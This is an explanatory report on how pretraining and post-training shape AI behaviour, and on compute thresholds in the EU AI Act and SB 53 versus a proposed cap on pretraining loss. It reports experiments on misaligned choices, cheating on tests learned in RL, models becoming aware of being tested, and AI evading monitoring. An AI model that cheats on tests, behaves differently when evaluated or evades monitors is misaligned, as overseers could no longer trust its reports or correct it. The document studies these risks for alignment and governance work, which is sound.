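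Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone puts in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with text supplied in the prompt. The group also argues that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, which can be removed, but a model needs no particular document to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. Filtering toxic text has sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

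Tice and colleagues studied propensities, with O'Brien's unfiltered model as a baseline. They pretrained other versions with different text about AI and asked each to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. For some versions they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in similar situations. They wrote no documents for one group of questions, to test whether the effect carried over.

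| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The difference remained after both models went through the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so a company could apply the method to a base model it already has. Training on the documents lowered the average score on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

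After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI unexpectedly made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The team suggests that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later, which fits O'Brien's caution about filtering propensities.

These experiments show that pretraining influences behaviour, but they only weakly support the idea that the writing of millions of people still controls it. Removing most of what the public had written about AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 points, while one small team's synthetic documents lowered them by 36. As developers generate more of their pretraining text, they gain the same kind of control over pretraining that they have over post-training.

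Nobody has shown that the effect survives the amount of RL that leading companies now use. Tice's team used small models and didn't test RL on checkable problems. The team had the models choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through hours of agent work. The added documents also didn't protect against emergent misalignment.

### How firmly each stage holds

| Behaviour | Where developers mainly set it | How firmly it holds |
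|---|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge | Pretraining text | Firmly, unless someone supplies the information or trains for long enough on good data |
| General tendencies, such as whether to deceive | Pretraining text and post-training together | Pretraining effects survive SFT and DPO in small models, but narrow fine-tuning can override good tendencies |
| Working habits, such as whether to cheat on tests | RL environments and graders | Strongly enough to spread to new tasks; further RL can reduce them |
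| Refusals, tone and format | SFT, preference training and graders | Well in a closed model, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can remove refusals from an open one |

The claim is strongest for the last two rows, which cover most of what users notice. Even for those rows, "whoever runs post-training" has to include suppliers, hired experts and, for open models, whoever trained the model most recently. For general tendencies, the evidence favours shared control, though the balance in the largest models is unknown. If a company wants its choices to last after it releases the weights, it has more reason to make them in pretraining, at least when they concern what the model knows.

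## Compute thresholds and the proposed cap on pretraining loss

Laws on advanced AI mostly use training compute to determine which models they cover. That made sense when bigger pretraining runs were the main way to improve models, but post-training can now make a model much more capable while adding little to its training compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which does not account for post-training at all.

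### How compute became the legal trigger

Legislators wanted a test they could apply before a model did any harm. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and the scaling laws suggested that compute predicted a model's capability. Only a few rich companies could afford the largest runs, so a high threshold exempted everyone else. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, calls these two advantages legibility and efficiency.

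President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a provider can try to rebut the presumption. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Act's other criteria are vague and regulators have limited staff.

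California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, returned to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers that train a model with more compute than that must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

### What the laws count

Both laws count post-training compute. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which under one of its recitals includes methods meant to improve a model before deployment, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL easily fits that description, though Caputo thought the Act's phrase would have to be stretched quite far to cover reasoning models. SB 53 explicitly adds the compute used for any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification to that of the original run.

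As a rule of thumb, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. Most fine-tuning would fall far below this threshold, but Cursor's Composer 1.5 would exceed it, since its post-training used more compute than the pretraining of its base model.

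The problem with the laws is that they count every FLOP equally. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The RL run for R1-Zero added 3.75% to that total.

| Training | Added FLOP | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| RL as in R1-Zero | 0.12 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
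| Fifty times as much RL | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | No |

The step from the first row to the second raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% and added little to the total compute. An outside company could have done the same to DeepSeek's base model with about a ninth of the compute that would make the company a provider under the one-third test.

RL runs have since become much larger, but a FLOP count still understates them. Beam, a model from Reflection AI, took less than four weeks of pretraining on 6,144 chips and then four weeks of RL on about 10,500, according to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), so RL used at least 1.7 times as much chip time. Suppose each chip averaged 10¹⁵ operations a second in pretraining and a quarter of that in RL, which uses chips less efficiently. Pretraining would then come to at most 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and RL to about 0.6 × 10²⁵.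 Under these assumptions, Reflection could have run ten times as much RL and used about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, still below California's threshold.

### Pressure to lower the threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued that a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs is too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less, and McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes RL. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him as saying that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, fell outside the rules because they relied on this threshold. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because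 the company believes it trains more efficiently.

A lower threshold would help for a while. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish's statement covers "most" models, so the largest Claude models may well have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. If so, a new model of the same quality would take about 10²⁶ FLOP and could fall below California's threshold. Another threefold gain would reduce the requirement to about 3 × 10²⁵. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as training grows more efficient, which is presumably why the AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold and SB 53 has a state agency review its definitions every year from 2027.

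The same arithmetic applies to proposals for international agreements. One, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster big enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that clusters too small to monitor may soon be big enough to exploit these advances, if they aren't already.

### Caputo's and Ord's arguments after 2026

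Caputo argued in early 2025, soon after disappointing results from large pretraining runs, that nearly every major AI regulation assumed larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities. If pretraining stalled, he wrote, many companies would reach the best level it allowed, which he called the "pretraining frontier", and would compete to get past it by other means. Chips would become easier to buy, export controls would become much less effective, and regulators would have to watch more companies and more kinds of research. Caputo recommended more transparency, larger regulatory staffs, and a search for other bottlenecks, such as specialised data or inference compute.

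OpenAI's loss figures support the premise for 2023 to 2025, when nearly all of the company's gains came after pretraining, but not for 2026. Caputo had allowed for a recovery in pretraining and expected existing rules to keep working if a breakthrough got past the shortage of data. Pretraining did recover, but the rules still became less accurate, because much of the recovery came from better methods, which cut the compute needed for a given level of ability. Magic, the coding startup that beat leading open base models with a run costing about $4 million, is close to the kind of newcomer Caputo had in mind. His forecast of plentiful chips looks worse, because developers found new uses for them, above all RL, which Lambert thinks now uses more compute than pretraining on balance.

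Toby Ord made a related argument in an early 2025 essay on how inference scaling would reshape AI governance. Ord argued that when inference compute is used to answer customers, training thresholds stop tracking what a model can do. On a rough estimate, 1,000 times the inference compute is worth 100 times the pretraining compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could then match one trained with 10²⁶ by using 1,000 times as much compute per answer, and the thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 would not count that extra compute. Running a model this way would be expensive, so Ord also expected fewer people to be able to run it at full strength, even if they had its weights.

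If developers instead use inference compute to train the next model, Ord thought the effects could range from a revival of pretraining to AI systems that repeatedly improve their successors. This use of inference compute has become more important since then. GPT-5 beat o3 with much shorter answers, so its advantage came from training that a threshold could in principle count. Developers may also be feeding reasoning models' solutions into pretraining. Inference compute at deployment is still a concern for the hardest tasks, where a customer willing to pay for very long answers gets a more capable system than regulators would expect from its training compute.

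### The proposal to cap loss

Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross the first limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the key passage, in which Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to get less reliable as models improve, and expects models to become more aware of being tested.

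Pachocki's argument depends on the view that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text. If that is right, a loss limit works regardless of how a developer reached that loss. If one company reached 0.70 with 10²⁶ FLOP and another with 10²⁵, a loss limit would apply equally to both, while a compute threshold between the two figures would miss the more efficient company. An employee of METR, speaking personally, made much the same point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that loss is better than compute alone because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

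Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Pachocki's post the most important thing the company had published in a while and hoped the field would agree to common limits. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, each to be passed only once adequate safeguards are in place. Ajeya Cotra of METR also welcomed loss as a natural measure to track and limit.

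The most obvious technical problem is that loss per token depends on the tokenizer, but this is fixable. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token. If a tokenizer split the same text into 30% more tokens, a loss of 0.90 would become 0.69, and the model would fall below a limit of 0.70 without being any better. Measuring loss per byte, as Microsoft AI does, removes this effect. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy and that nobody had yet proposed a specific rule.

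### Kaplan's objections

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) sets out three objections that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised to using loss as the limit, though he welcomed the idea of shared measures.

First, pretraining loss does not measure the capability that RL adds. A limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model. This example is a good argument against using loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal also mentions other measurements, and he lists progress outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses.

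Second, a developer can raise a model's loss with little effort and without making the model weaker. Suppose a company altered its base model to put 10% of its probability on tokens that never come next. The probability of every correct token would fall by a tenth, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. That would hide nearly all of the progress from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and a little further training could undo the change. An auditor would probably catch this trick, but could easily miss a subtler one, such as an unusual choice of training data. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Kaplan's preferred tests of finished models have a similar weakness, since developers can hold back the training that would raise the score.

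The third objection, and the most serious of the three, is that companies would respond to a cap on pretraining by doing more RL, which Kaplan considers the riskier way to gain capability. A cap could therefore make the remaining progress more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to its recent incidents. The size of the added danger depends on the quality of the graders. A company might end up with a safer model if it used the time to repair its environments, but probably not if it rushed to buy new ones.

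Kaplan would track three things besides loss: how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last overlaps with Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed publishing how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check such figures from inside the company. Kaplan would combine the measures with Dario Amodei's proposal that a company wait for a period after training a new model before using it to develop a stronger one.

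### How much a cap would slow progress

The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, examined a simple version of the proposal in which companies train no model with a lower pretraining loss for at least the next few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that this would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI development.

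Besides gaming, the group's main worry is what it calls overhang. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the cap kept companies from using them in large runs. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, capability could jump back close to its old trend. For example, if better methods alone kept lowering the achievable loss at OpenAI's 2026 rate, a year-long cap would leave an unused reduction of about 0.16. The group thinks the cap would still slow development, and that overhang makes it a bad idea only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Almost all other ways of slowing AI create some overhang too. The group would prefer a version that also limited research on pretraining methods.

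Larsen and colleagues also think post-training alone may be enough to turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. Such a system could then probably build even smarter ones without violating the cap. They treat this as a reason to add further limits later, not to reject the cap.

Ivanov offers a number. If the regression on open reasoning models carries over to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.75 times the current speed. At the central estimate, a gain that now takes a year would take almost two. The rough figures available for OpenAI and Anthropic differ a lot:

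| Models | Share of the gain that came without lower loss | Implied speed under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 to o3 | at least three-quarters | at least 0.75 times |
| Open reasoning models, January 2025 to July 2026 | about half | about 0.5 times |
| Anthropic's unreleased models, August to November 2026 | about a third | about 0.35 times |

The last row is based on very few models. Still, a cap on pretraining loss might slow Anthropic considerably now, though it would have had little effect on OpenAI in 2024.

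The table assumes that a cap would change nothing else, which is unlikely. Companies would move researchers and chips from pretraining to post-training, which would make progress faster than the last column implies. But in the chess experiments, RL produced larger gains when it started from a better pretrained model, so returns to RL might shrink if pretrained models stopped improving. "At most halve" is therefore a reasonable guess but not a strict limit, because the smaller returns to RL could outweigh the extra resources for post-training.

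Most of the disagreement about the cap comes from this split. Pachocki thinks other techniques mostly make use of what pretraining creates, so a limit on pretraining would eventually hold back everything else. Kaplan thinks RL contributes enough that companies could keep advancing under the cap. Larsen's group thinks even a small slowdown is worth having, so it doesn't need a precise split, but it expects the cap to fail if post-training can produce a superhuman researcher without a better base model.

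Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers a cap on compute, followed by mandatory delays before companies deploy new models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the compute a company spends on improving capabilities at any stage. Unlike the thresholds in current law, their cap would cover experiments, which use most research compute, as well as final training runs. It would still leave compute for safety work and for giving outsiders access to models. Companies would have an incentive to relabel capabilities research as safety work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless projects than leave useful capabilities research unrestricted.
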